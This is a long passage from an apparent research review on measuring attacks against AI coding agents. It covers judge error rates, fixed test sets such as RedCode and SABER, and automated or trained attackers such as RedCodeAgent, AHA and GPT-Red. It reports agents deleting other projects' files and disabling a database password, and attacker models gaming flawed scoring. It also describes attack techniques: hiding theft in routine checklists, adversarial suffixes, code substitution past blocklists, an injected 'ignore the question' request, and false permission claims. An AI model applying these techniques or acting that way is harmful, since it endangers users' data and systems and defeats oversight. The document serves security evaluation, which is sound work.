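A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and these errors are independent, 200 attempts against an agent that resists them all will produce at least one false success 87% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues saw this kind of error with a jailbreak method that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, the method appeared to be the best but came last once they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request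 instead of stopping at the first.

### What the attacker knows and what the product adds

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows how much an attacker's resources can change the measured success rate. With Qwen3.6-35B as the target model, one fixed injection succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo test cases, while the paper's automated attacker succeeded in more than 70%. The automated attacker knew what the user had asked for, saw the agent's actions after each try, learned whether the attack had worked, and had hundreds of tries per test case.

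An attacker who plants text in a public project rarely knows what the next developer will ask for, but can install the same agent and practise in private, so hundreds of tries with full feedback are plausible. The target model in this test had no added defences, whereas a real product might have a sandbox, an automatic reviewer or approval prompts. Damianakis and Psounis say their numbers favour the attacker and are not an estimate of the risk in real use.

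Even a short instruction can change the compliance rate. When Saha and colleagues told agents to check the request and the project for possible harm before starting, the rate fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models they tried and hardly changed for the fifth, Qwen3.

### An audit of published rates

In June 2026, Saban published an audit of six recent papers on attacks against agents that operate a computer, mostly through a browser. Saban concludes that nobody can fully reproduce the results of four of the papers, because their target models had been retired and the researchers had not released their attack text. The audit's details support the point about attack text better than the point about retired models. No paper's attack text had been fully released, but Saban lists only one paper's target as wholly unavailable.

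The papers also counted different things as a successful attack. One paper's headline rate of 58% was the share of runs in which the agent began to follow the attacker's instructions. The agent completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17% of runs, depending on the model.

Saban then wrote new attacks based on the papers' descriptions and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 attacks on multi-step browser tasks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. If the task with the outdated bank balance is included, two of 158 attacks succeeded. The original attacks might have done better, because several of the papers had used automated methods to optimise the attacks' wording.

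The same models did far worse as coding agents, when the attack came in a malicious skill:

| Model | Browser attacks that succeeded | Best coding attack | All coding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 140 (both models together) | 40 of 40 | 40 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | Included above | 79 of 100 | 227 of 340 |

All 40 successes against Sonnet 4.6 came from one method, which hid the theft in a long checklist of routine steps. The other two methods failed all 80 times. The 33% average therefore doesn't reflect the success rate of any of the three methods, and more tries with either of the failing methods might also have failed.

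Saban argues that safety training has covered browser attacks, which researchers study heavily, much better than attacks on coding agents. In Anthropic's own browser tests, the attack success rate fell from 49% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

But Saban's two tests differed in more than the type of task. A program looked for forbidden actions in the browser runs, while a language model judged the coding runs. The coding agents' commands received scripted replies instead of running, so a success in the coding test means the agent issued the harmful commands, not that any data left a machine. The attack text differed too, and an agent has more reason to trust a skill its user installed than a notice on a web page.

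The judge agreed with a manual check at least 90% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The results are good evidence that a model with a low rate on browser tasks can still be unsafe as a coding agent. They don't show how much of the gap comes from safety training and how much from the other differences between the tests.

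## What do fixed test sets find, and what do they miss?

A fixed test set is a list of test cases that researchers write in advance. Every agent gets the same cases, and they do not change in response to what the agent does. A good score therefore means only that the agent handled the dangers on the list, as the researchers worded them.

### How researchers built RedCode

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a fixed test set for coding agents. Its larger part, RedCode-Exec, tests whether an agent will carry out a risky operation when its user asks. The researchers began with 25 risk scenarios, 12 from older tests of agent safety and 13 from code examples in the CWE catalogue, and wrote a short Python program for each. One program deletes a file that the computer uses to keep track of its users, and another sends such a file to an outside server.

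Two language models then wrote variations on each program, for example by renaming variables or using a different library. The researchers threw out the harmless and overlong ones, ran the rest in a sandbox without an agent to confirm that each had its intended effect, and kept 30 per scenario, or 750 in all. GPT-4 translated the programs for 20 of the scenarios into Bash, a command-line language. It also described every program in plain English, once briefly and once step by step. Together, the programs and descriptions made 4,050 test cases.

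Each test case has its own script that checks the agent's reply, the program's output and the state of the sandbox, then records the result as a rejection, a failed execution or a successful attack.

RedCode-Gen, the smaller part of RedCode, has 160 requests to write malware, 20 for each of eight categories such as ransomware. Each request gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the agent has to write the code. GPT-4 judges whether the code is complete, and VirusTotal's scanners check it for malware.

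Guo and colleagues later used a different number of tests in their 2025 study of RedCodeAgent, an automated attacker: 810 execution tests (27 scenarios with 30 plain-English cases each) and the 160 malware requests.

### What the 2024 tests found

The original RedCode study ran the execution tests on 19 combinations of harness and model. The models included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date. Agents refused more often when a request would affect the operating system or important files than when the code contained a bug. Attacks also succeeded more often when written in plain English than when written as code. With GPT-3.5 as the model, 79% of attacks succeeded when the user supplied the Python program, and 88% when the user described the same program step by step.

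GPT-3.5 refused 88% of the malware requests on its own but only 31% as an agent that could revise its work. Claude Opus refused at least about 97% either way. VirusTotal flagged at most 5.6% of any agent's programs, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the models' malware was still far less malicious than human-written malware. That conclusion may understate the danger, because these programs were new and VirusTotal is best at detecting known malware.

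*RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models, without any harness, on 473 requests for malicious code. The models refused 28.7% of the requests on average. They refused 61% of requests that contained words such as "virus" or "attack", but only 28% of those that described malicious behaviour without such words. They refused 11.5% of requests to complete or translate existing malicious code.

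The requests with and without the giveaway words differed in more than wording, so wording may not explain the whole gap. RedCode includes a cleaner comparison, in a scenario where the agent has to download a harmful web page. The original addresses contained words such as "dangerous". When the researchers replaced those words with random characters and left the pages unchanged, one agent's refusal rate fell from 23% to 0.8%. Real attackers don't put such warnings in their web addresses, so the original cases made that agent look more careful than it was.

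### Danger that comes from the project

In RedCode and RMCBench, the user asks directly for something harmful. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a reasonable request and puts the danger in the project. Each of its 716 tasks starts with a sandboxed workspace with files such as source code and configuration settings, and often a version history. Changes persist during a run, so an early mistake can affect everything the model does afterwards. The researchers judge the whole run from the commands, the model's messages and the changes to the workspace.

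The table shows how often the models did harm. It excludes runs in which they made no progress or refused even though they could have proceeded safely.

| Source of the danger | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in project files or tool output | 289 | 43.7% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| A risky shortcut, with no attacker | 186 | 60.2% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
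| A warning in the project that makes the request unsafe | 241 | 63.1% | 66.5% | 82.5% |
| All tasks | 716 | 54.7% | 63.9% | 73.8% |

In one of the shortcut tasks, the user asks the model to clear out one project's old files from a machine that several projects share. A slower tool moves only that project's files into quarantine, but the model has to read local notes before using it. A faster tool deletes the storage area that all the projects use. Opus 4.6 read the notes and moved the right files. DeepSeek-R1 chose the faster tool and deleted other projects' files too. Neither model refused, and refusing would have been wrong, so a test that only counts refusals would have scored them the same.

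Opus 4.6 did harm in about 47% of all runs and GPT-5.4 in about 53%. Opus 4.6 finished the job safely in 31%. The researchers built a trap into every task, so these rates don't describe everyday work. The scoring seems reasonably reliable. Fixed rules identified 70% of the harmful runs and a language model identified the rest. People checked 360 of the language model's decisions and agreed with 350.

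A more serious limitation is that the researchers ran all 13 models in a simple harness of their own rather than in the products built on them, so the tests left out protections such as Claude Code's automatic reviewer and Codex's approval rules. To see how much the harness mattered, they repeated 100 of the tasks in two others. The average harm rate fell only slightly, from 70.5% to about 68%, and Hu and colleagues conclude that their central findings hold across harnesses.

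The results for the two strongest models changed much more than the average did. GPT-5.4 did harm in 54 of the 100 tasks in the original harness, but in 34 and 29 in the other two. For Opus 4.6, the numbers were 45, 33 and 32. A hundred tasks is a small sample, but both models did less harm in both of the other harnesses, so the headline figures probably overstate how often they would do harm in a better harness. The study does not show how often they would do harm in a commercial one.

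### What fixed cases are good for

The harness comparison was possible only because every model faced the same 100 tasks in each harness. An adaptive attacker would have sent different attacks to each harness, so a difference in scores could have come from the attacks instead of the harness.

The same property lets a developer measure the effect of a single change. RedCode added safety instructions to the GPT-3.5 agent's prompt and reran the Python cases. The instructions helped, but most attacks still succeeded. The success rate fell from 79% to 62% when the user supplied code, but only from 88% to 83% when the user described the steps in plain English.

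Programmers call this kind of rerun a regression test when they use it to check that an update has not broken something. Such a test can catch an increase in harm like the one in SABER, where DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 79.6% of the runs that counted, compared with 72.4% for the older DeepSeek-V3. The newer model also had more chances to do damage, because it got stuck or refused needlessly about half as often. A team that upgraded because of better coding scores could easily have missed the increase in harm.

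Fixed sets also take little work to run, although writing them takes much more. A researcher who reviewed SABER's tasks had to revise 501 of the 716, mostly to fix how they ran or how the judging worked. Other teams can then download the finished tasks and use scripts for most of the scoring.

A model may act differently each time it is given the same test case, so results can vary between runs. Hu and colleagues ran each model once on each task in the main experiment, so differences of two or three percentage points between models could be due to chance.

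### Attackers can try again

The most common criticism of fixed cases is that testing stops after one failed attack. In RedCode, an agent called OpenCodeInterpreter did better than the others, which the researchers attribute to restrictions written into its harness, including a list of forbidden commands. The later RedCodeAgent study found that the agent would sometimes delete a file it had refused to delete before if the request used different code that was not on the list. The fixed case had correctly recorded the refusal, but an attacker would have needed only a small change to the request to get the file deleted.

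A low attack success rate on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe against a determined attacker. In the AUTOPI tests, for example, an adaptive attacker did far better than a fixed injection. A high rate is more informative, because an attacker who can revise the text should do at least as well as one using text that wasn't tailored to the agent.

The criticism is weak where there is no attacker, as in SABER's tasks about shortcuts and warnings. For those tasks, it matters much more whether the projects and requests resemble real work.

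### Old cases get easier

Once a test set is public, developers can train their models on its cases or on similar ones. Before building SABER, Hu and colleagues ran the same 13 models on nine existing test sets. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had an attack success rate of 0.0% on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections from 2024. The score alone doesn't distinguish training on familiar patterns from a real improvement in resisting injections.

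The same two models did harm in 44% and 64% of the SABER runs with hostile instructions in the project. Comparing these rates with the InjecAgent results exaggerates the difference, because SABER counts any harm during the task, and across all the models only 59% of the harmful runs in that group came from following the planted instructions. Even after a generous allowance for this, a zero on InjecAgent clearly did not carry over to a new setting.

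The choice of test set matters a lot for weaker models. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 7.5% of the time on InjecAgent and 87.2% of the time on AgentDyn, a 2026 set of injections into longer tasks. A newer set isn't always harder, though, since attacks on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a 0.0% success rate on AgentDyn as well.

Published jailbreaks seem to lose their effect in a similar way. When Chen and colleagues added jailbreak texts from a well-known website to requests that contained no giveaway words, the average refusal rate rose from 28% to 36%. A tester who used only those texts would therefore have overestimated the models' safety. Some agents in the RedCode study also refused more often when a persuasive introduction came before the code. The researchers suggest that these agents had recognised an attempt to get around their safeguards.

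When the leading models all score zero, a test set can no longer rank them. It is still worth running after each update, because a rise from zero would be a clear warning.

### Researchers decide what counts as danger

Nine of RedCode's 25 scenarios involve code with a technical bug, such as a program that doesn't handle unexpected input. If the agent runs the program as asked, this counts as a successful attack. But running it in a sandbox harms nobody, and a user who asks an agent to run a program usually wants it run. The danger comes later, if someone puts the code into a real product. An agent that runs the program and points out the bug is still counted as unsafe, though it has arguably done the right thing.

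The number of cases can also make a test set look broader than it is. RedCode's 750 Python programs are variations on 25 ideas. InjecAgent gets its 1,054 cases by combining each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools a user might be using.

Kumar and colleagues, who compiled the Agent Incident Registry, checked how much of their catalogue InjecAgent covers. They sort incidents by attack surface, the part of a system through which the trouble came, and have 12 categories. InjecAgent's cases fall into three of them:

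| Attack surface | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistants | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine | 0 | 0% |

The nine with no cases include skills and plugins, MCP servers and an agent's stored memory. Every case starts with an attacker's text, so an agent could score perfectly and still delete a production database during ordinary work.

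The count of three depends on interpretation, because all of InjecAgent's cases run in one generic harness, and Kumar and colleagues assigned them to surfaces by the kind of tool the user was working with. InjecAgent is designed to test one kind of attack, so its narrow coverage is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when a company presents a low score as evidence that its coding agent is safe in general.

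SABER covers more cases, including accidents and some tasks with MCP-style tools or skills, but its researchers also had to decide what counts as harm. In one run, Opus 4.6 turned off the password requirement for a database in what looked like a production system. The automatic judge labeled this safe, but a human reviewer labeled it harmful, even though only programs on the same machine could reach the database. SABER also simulates outside services and leaves out cloud permissions, so it could miss attacks that depend on how a real service works. The simulators in the GitInject study missed attacks of this kind.

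### Automated attackers need a list too

Despite these criticisms, fixed sets are still useful for building attackers that adapt, because a program that searches for attacks needs goals and a way to tell when it has met them. RedCodeAgent took its goals from the 810 execution tests, the 160 malware requests and 182 of RMCBench's requests. For the execution tests, it also used scripts that check the sandbox, and it used their feedback to decide whether to keep trying.

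An automated attacker of this kind can get past a list of forbidden commands and replace wording that models have learned to recognise. It doesn't test for harms that the researchers left off their list of goals. If a goal is to make the agent delete a particular file, the attacker may find many ways to do so, but it won't check whether the agent would delete the wrong file while working for an honest user.

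## How does an automated attacking agent search for failures?

An automated attacking agent takes a harmful goal, sends the target agent a request, looks at the result and tries something else. RedCodeAgent was the first such system designed specifically for coding agents. Guo and colleagues released it in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. RedCodeAgent takes its goals from fixed test sets such as RedCode, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, makes its decisions.

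### From a goal to a stored lesson

Every case goes through the same loop:

1. A tester supplies a risk scenario, such as deleting sensitive files, and a description of the exact act.
2. RedCodeAgent searches its memory for the three most similar attacks that have worked before.
3. It sends the target the original request. If that fails, it rewords the request or picks a tool to change it.
4. The target agent replies, and may run code in a sandbox.
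5. A script checks the sandbox and reports a success, a refusal or a failed attempt, along with the reason, for example that the file still exists.
6. After a failure, RedCodeAgent returns to step 3, up to a limit of 35 steps. After a success, it writes a short reflection and stores it with the full record of the attack.

Guo and colleagues print one of these records in full. The goal was to get OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source coding agent, to write and run a reverse shell. A reverse shell is a program that connects to another computer and gives that computer a command line on the victim's machine. OpenCodeInterpreter refused the plain request, and refused again after RedCodeAgent had used two tools that add odd-looking text to a request. A third tool, which suggests alternative code, refused to help. After one more failure, RedCodeAgent tried a tool called AdvPrompter, and OpenCodeInterpreter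 wrote a program and ran it. The ten steps took just under five minutes.

The paper presents this as an attack route that the other methods had missed, but the record is weak evidence for that. The program printed in the paper connects to the other computer and redirects its own input and output, but it never starts a shell. It apparently counted as a success because it ran without errors and displayed the expected closing message. The stored reflection also wrongly lists AdvPrompter among the tools that had failed. The list of steps is correct, so the agent could still learn from it in later cases.

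### How the memory picks its examples

RedCodeAgent gives each stored attack a score and retrieves the three highest:

S = S_r + S_t − ρL

S_r is the similarity between the stored risk scenario and the current one, and S_t is the similarity between the two descriptions. To measure similarity, a small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1. L is the number of steps the stored attack took (its trajectory length), and ρ sets the penalty for each step, with Guo and colleagues using 0.02.

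Suppose one stored attack has similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 and took 4 steps. Its score is 1.50 − 0.08 = 1.42. Another is a closer match, at 0.85 and 0.75, but took 12 steps, so its score is 1.60 − 0.24 = 1.36. RedCodeAgent ranks the first higher because the eight extra steps lower the second attack's score by 0.16, while its closer match raises it by only 0.10.

In the main experiment, S_r probably made no difference. The researchers ran each of the 27 risk scenarios separately, starting with an empty memory, so every stored attack came from the same scenario as the current case. The length penalty also had little effect. RedCodeAgent succeeded in 70.12% of cases without the penalty. With ρ = 1, which lets length outweigh almost any difference in similarity, it succeeded in 73.70% and used slightly fewer steps. When all the stored attacks come from the same scenario, it seems to matter little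 which ones the agent retrieves.

### The tools

Four of the five tools are general jailbreak methods, which Guo and colleagues also tested separately as baselines. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, GCG, as a way to find a string of text that makes a chatbot accept a harmful request. GCG starts with an arbitrary string, calculates which small replacements would make an agreeable opening to the chatbot's reply more likely, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The final string often looks like nonsense.

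This calculation requires access to a model's inner workings, so Guo and colleagues ran GCG on a different open coding model and relied on the resulting strings also working on their targets. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter are models trained to write such additions directly. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts by combining and mutating them, and is designed to keep them readable.

The fifth tool, code substitution, is specific to coding agents. It uses another language model to write different code with the same effect, which can get past a list of forbidden commands.

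### Results on five coding agents

The main test used 810 requests to carry out risky operations, 30 for each scenario. This table shows the results on OpenCodeInterpreter. Baselines with retries got up to three rounds of changes and three queries.

| Method | Success | Refused | Accepted but failed | Success with retries | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 55.46% | 14.70% | 29.84% | Not reported | 36 |
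| GCG | 54.69% | 12.84% | 32.47% | 59.14% | 71 |
| AdvPrompter | 46.42% | 14.57% | 39.01% | 58.15% | 133 |
| AmpleGCG | 41.11% | 32.59% | 26.30% | 47.16% | 45 |
| AutoDAN | 29.26% | 27.65% | 43.09% | 39.26% | 52 |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.47% | 7.53% | 20.00% | Built in | 121 |

RedCodeAgent's success rate was 17 percentage points higher than that of the unmodified requests. Refusals fell by about 7 points and failed attempts by about 10, so more than half of the gain came from getting the target agent to finish tasks it had already accepted. The same was true of the other four agents in the study. Much of what RedCodeAgent does, then, is state requests more clearly and correct them when the code doesn't work, as an honest programmer would.

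Some of the rewording only removed giveaway words that a real attacker would not have used. For example, RedCodeAgent changed "dangerous alias" to "customized alias".

The attacks also worked on commercial products. On Cursor, success rose from 62.60% to 72.72%, and on Codeium, which later became Windsurf, from 60.98% to 69.88%. Neither product offered a way for a program to send it requests, so RedCodeAgent did not search them for weaknesses directly. Instead, the researchers used semi-automatic scripts to enter prompts that RedCodeAgent had already refined on a different agent, OpenCodeInterpreter. A new search on each product might have succeeded in more cases, but the test shows that much of the improved wording carried over to both products.

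The largest gains came on requests to write malware. OpenCodeInterpreter complied with 9% of RedCode's unmodified requests and 59% of RedCodeAgent's. GPT-4o judged these results and counted even incomplete malware as a success. Human reviewers agreed with 90.5% of the successes, which would lower the 59% to about 53%.

In a small extra test, RedCodeAgent tried to get the code-writing agent OpenCodeInterpreter to write vulnerable code. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 requests for a login program and counted a success when the agent's code let in a user without the right password, through a well-known flaw called SQL injection. Few attack simulations check the delivered code in this way. OpenCodeInterpreter wrote vulnerable code for 15 of the original requests and 20 of the versions modified by RedCodeAgent. The 15 successes with unmodified requests suggest that ordinary security tests would have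 found many of these flaws.

### Why jailbreaks often made attacks less successful

All four jailbreak methods did worse on OpenCodeInterpreter than the unmodified requests. AmpleGCG more than doubled the refusals. AdvPrompter left refusals unchanged, but the agent failed more often at the tasks it accepted. AutoDAN increased both refusals and failures on accepted tasks. In one case, it turned a request for a script into a piece of creative writing. OpenCodeInterpreter, which was trained for programming, replied that it only answered questions about computer science.

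GCG's search tries to make a chatbot begin its reply by agreeing, because Zou and colleagues found that a chatbot that starts this way usually continues with the harmful content. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adopts their paper's method of scoring replies, which looks for refusal phrases. Neither the search nor the scoring checks whether the resulting code works.

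Adding text to a request can also make the model worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

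jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers after a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. The tax reached 91% on school maths problems for one method, PAIR, while some other methods barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak got past the refusal did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

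PAIR's loop resembles RedCodeAgent's, with one language model rewriting the request until another judges that the target has complied. Unlike PAIR, RedCodeAgent is instructed not to change the goal, and it has a sandbox check that is meant to reject attacks that no longer do the original damage, although the reverse-shell case suggests that the check can miss some.

Nikolić and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, has since fallen for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. However, a preliminary test on an agent task found a loss of 40% with a version of Opus 4.6, so jailbreaks may still substantially reduce the performance of coding agents.

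Jailbreaks help when refusal is the main obstacle. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of RedCode's unmodified requests to write malware, and the GCG jailbreak raised the success rate from 9% to 36%. The agent did not have to run the malware. It refused only 15% of the unmodified requests to carry out the 810 risky operations, so a jailbreak had much less room to raise the success rate there.

### How much does adapting add?

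The comparison between RedCodeAgent's 72.47% and GCG's 54.69% is uneven because RedCodeAgent can try several methods on each case and learns from the sandbox why an attack failed. The baselines with retries had more attempts but no comparable guidance.

Guo and colleagues also compared RedCodeAgent with the combined results of the unmodified request and the four jailbreak methods, counting a case as broken if any of the five succeeded. Together, these broke 68.64% of cases, about 4 percentage points fewer than RedCodeAgent. A tester who tried them in order and stopped at the first success would need about 150 seconds per case, compared with 121 for RedCodeAgent. Adapting the attack was therefore modestly better than trying every method.

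Easy cases also make it hard to tell how well the search works. RedCodeAgent tries the original request first, and that request alone succeeds in about 449 of the 810 cases. This is probably the main reason the paper found that 91.1% of successful attacks took no more than four steps. Of the roughly 361 cases where the original request failed, RedCodeAgent succeeded in about 38%, and the four jailbreak methods together succeeded in about 30%.

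Most of RedCodeAgent's advantage depends on its memory. When the researchers shuffled the cases, its success rate against OpenCodeInterpreter was 70.25% with the memory on and 61.23% with it off. Without the memory, it did worse than the five simple methods combined. Its success rate against a second target, built on a standard agent design called ReAct, fell similarly, from 77.78% to 68.02%.

The test cases suit RedCodeAgent's memory unusually well because each scenario contains 30 variations on one idea, so an attack that works on the first is likely to work on many of the others. The gain from memory is real, since attackers in practice also reuse what works, but it shows how fast RedCodeAgent can repeat a success rather than how well it finds a new kind of failure. Starting with 36 successful attacks in memory did not help, and gave an attack success rate of 70.86%.

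The number of tools mattered less:

| Tools available | Success on OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|
| GCG only | 65.68% |
| GCG and code substitution | 70.28% |
| All five | 72.47% |
| Seven | 71.83% |
| Eight | 69.04% |

Guo and colleagues suggest that the extra tools were not very effective. The small differences may also be due to chance, since the paper gives both 71.83% and 69.64% for what appears to be the same seven-tool set-up. A more useful experiment would have removed every tool and left only the feedback, the memory and GPT-4o-mini's own rewording. Without that experiment, it isn't clear that RedCodeAgent needs jailbreak tools at all.

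A stronger model made little difference. The success rate was 74.07% with GPT-4o. It was lower with Llama 3.3 70B, at 58.02%, mainly because more than a third of that model's tool calls had the wrong format. All three models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what a current model could do in the same role.

### What the 82 "unique vulnerabilities" are

Guo and colleagues say that RedCodeAgent found 82 unique vulnerabilities in OpenCodeInterpreter and 78 in the ReAct agent. Each is a test case where RedCodeAgent succeeded and every baseline failed, not necessarily a separate flaw in the software. With 30 variations per scenario, 82 cases could come from as few as three scenarios, and one change to the agent might fix dozens of them.

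RedCodeAgent broke 587 cases, and the five simple methods together broke 556. If RedCodeAgent broke 82 cases that the simple methods missed, then both broke about 505, and the simple methods broke about 51 that RedCodeAgent missed. These estimates assume that the published totals come from the same runs. Running both would have broken about 79% of the cases, so a tester who wants the fullest list of failures should run both.

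### Who is attacking whom?

In nearly all of these tests the attacker is the user, so the results reveal little about prompt injection, where the user is innocent.

Guo and colleagues ran one experiment they call prompt injection. They took an ordinary programming question, added an instruction to ignore it, and then added a risky request. But they put all of this in the user's own message, so the agent had no way to tell an attacker's words from its user's. The change lowered the refusal rate from 18.52% to 13.46% and left the success rate almost the same. The experiment didn't test how the agent would treat the same text in a bug report or an instruction file, and it didn't use RedCodeAgent's search.

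Whether an agent's obedience is a flaw depends on who gives the order. If a developer asks an agent to delete a file on the developer's own machine, deleting it may be right, since the developer could have done it anyway. A warning would still be useful for an important system file, because people make mistakes and sometimes paste in requests they found online. Obedience becomes a vulnerability when the person giving orders has less access than the agent, as when a stranger can call an agent in a public project's build pipeline. RedCodeAgent's scoring treats all these situations alike.

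Requests for malware are easier to interpret because the attacker may get code they could not have written alone. The sandbox feedback is also realistic when the attacker is the user, because a user can see whether an attack worked.

The choice of targets further limits the findings. OpenCodeInterpreter, MetaGPT and the version of Cursor in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are out of date. OpenCodeInterpreter ran on a small model and had only three rounds to finish each request, whereas a current agent may make hundreds of tool calls. The threat model also assumes that nobody approves the agent's actions.

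Other teams cannot easily repeat the tests on newer agents. Guo and colleagues say in their paper that their code is available, but in April 2026 their public repository contained only a notice that they were still organising the code. They also withhold the full set of successful prompts and the attack memory to limit misuse.

### Storing explanations instead of attacks

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes AHA, an attacking system that stores explanations of why attacks worked instead of the attacks themselves. Because a stored attack doesn't show why it worked, a tester who sees it fail after an update can't tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or the attack's wording no longer suits the new version.

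AHA states a hypothesis before it writes each attack, so it can't invent an explanation after a success. For example, it might hypothesize that an agent will accept a claim of ownership in place of proof. It also records what would refute the hypothesis, in this case the agent checking who the owner is. It then runs the attack in a new sandbox, and a separate part of the system compares the agent's actions with the hypothesis and marks the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or undecided.

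AHA keeps an explanation only if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from an attack that did the intended harm, and a high enough confidence score:

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests give a score of 4/6 (0.67), which passes, while three in five give 4/7 (0.57), which is too low. Every ten rounds, another model reviews the collection for gaps and for explanations that merely exploit the scoring.

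Mao and colleagues tested AHA on Claude Code and Codex. The models inside them were MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, so the results don't show how either product performs with its usual Claude or GPT models. After the search, AHA had one try at each new test case, with no feedback. The researchers compared it with five other automated methods and with the attacks that came with each test set. These are the average success rates across both harnesses and all three models:

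| Test set | AHA | Best other automated method | Test set's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard (harmful requests from the user) | 76.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn (injected text) | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| DTap (both) | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Average of the three | 47.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |

On average, AHA beat the strongest of five rival methods by 14 points, the paper's headline result, but it beat the test sets' own attacks, which needed no search, by only 10. It had no lead on DTap. The rivals also searched with Qwen-3.7-Max, while AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. When Mao and colleagues ran AHA with the same Qwen model against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, it only tied the best rival on AgentHazard, at 70.0%. It kept a clear lead on injected text, at 33.9%, against 26.8% for the best rival in the main experiment. AHA therefore seems most useful for prompt injection,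 which RedCodeAgent hardly tested.

In one set-up, removing the separate reviewer barely changed AHA's success rate during the search, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new cases fell by 17.8 points. An attacker that scores well while searching may have learned tricks that work only on the cases it has seen. RedCodeAgent was tested on the same cases it used to build its memory, so its results could hide this problem.

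The 117 explanations that AHA kept fall into eight families. The largest (29) covers false claims of permission. The second largest (23) covers harm split into steps that look harmless separately, such as routine edits that together remove a security check from a build pipeline. The explanations only partly carry over to other agents. When Mao and colleagues moved them between Claude Code and Codex, the average success rate was 39.3%, about 6 to 9 percentage points lower than for explanations found on the agent under attack.

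Developers can also use an explanation to decide what to fix. Mao and colleagues wrote one safeguard for each family that appeared on AgentHazard, such as checking authorisation before a privileged action or looking at the combined effect of several edits. Together, the safeguards cut the average attack success rate on that test set from 76.1% to 35.0%. With a general-purpose safety filter, the rate was about 14 points higher than with these. However, the researchers only replayed existing attacks and did not let AHA search for ways around the safeguards.

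## What does training the attacker add?

RedCodeAgent and AHA improve by storing text, such as past attacks or explanations, and adding it to the prompt of a language model that never changes. An attacker can also improve through training, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many attacks, a program scores each one, and training makes the kinds of attack that scored well more likely.

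An attacker that searches with a fixed model needs no training run and can use any model its owner can access. But Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Against Agent* that most such attackers start from scratch on every case. Those that keep notes need extra computation each time the model rereads them. Training builds lessons from earlier cases into the model itself, but it can take tens of thousands of queries to the target, and the trained attacker often does badly against targets it has not met before.

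### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, is an attempt to train an attacker that works on unfamiliar targets too. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. They trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI had recently spent on the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. They call the target agents "defenders" and train them at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

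1. The training system picks a task, a set of files and a defender. Most tasks come from the ordinary training of OpenAI's models, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code.
2. It chooses where the hostile text will go, usually in the output of one tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a key or deleting a folder. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original content at that spot.
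3. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, comments from judging models and often the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words. It can revise the attack and try again.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not control. An invalid attack earns no reward.
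5. The system inserts the final attack into the defender's work and lets the defender continue from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Training updates both models.

The defender has to finish the task because it could otherwise win by refusing to do anything. The validity check is needed because a model trained for a reward will also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one exercise, a defender was told not to use emoji or pictorial symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program was set up to count that as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common, so some of the successes in training are probably due to bad scoring.

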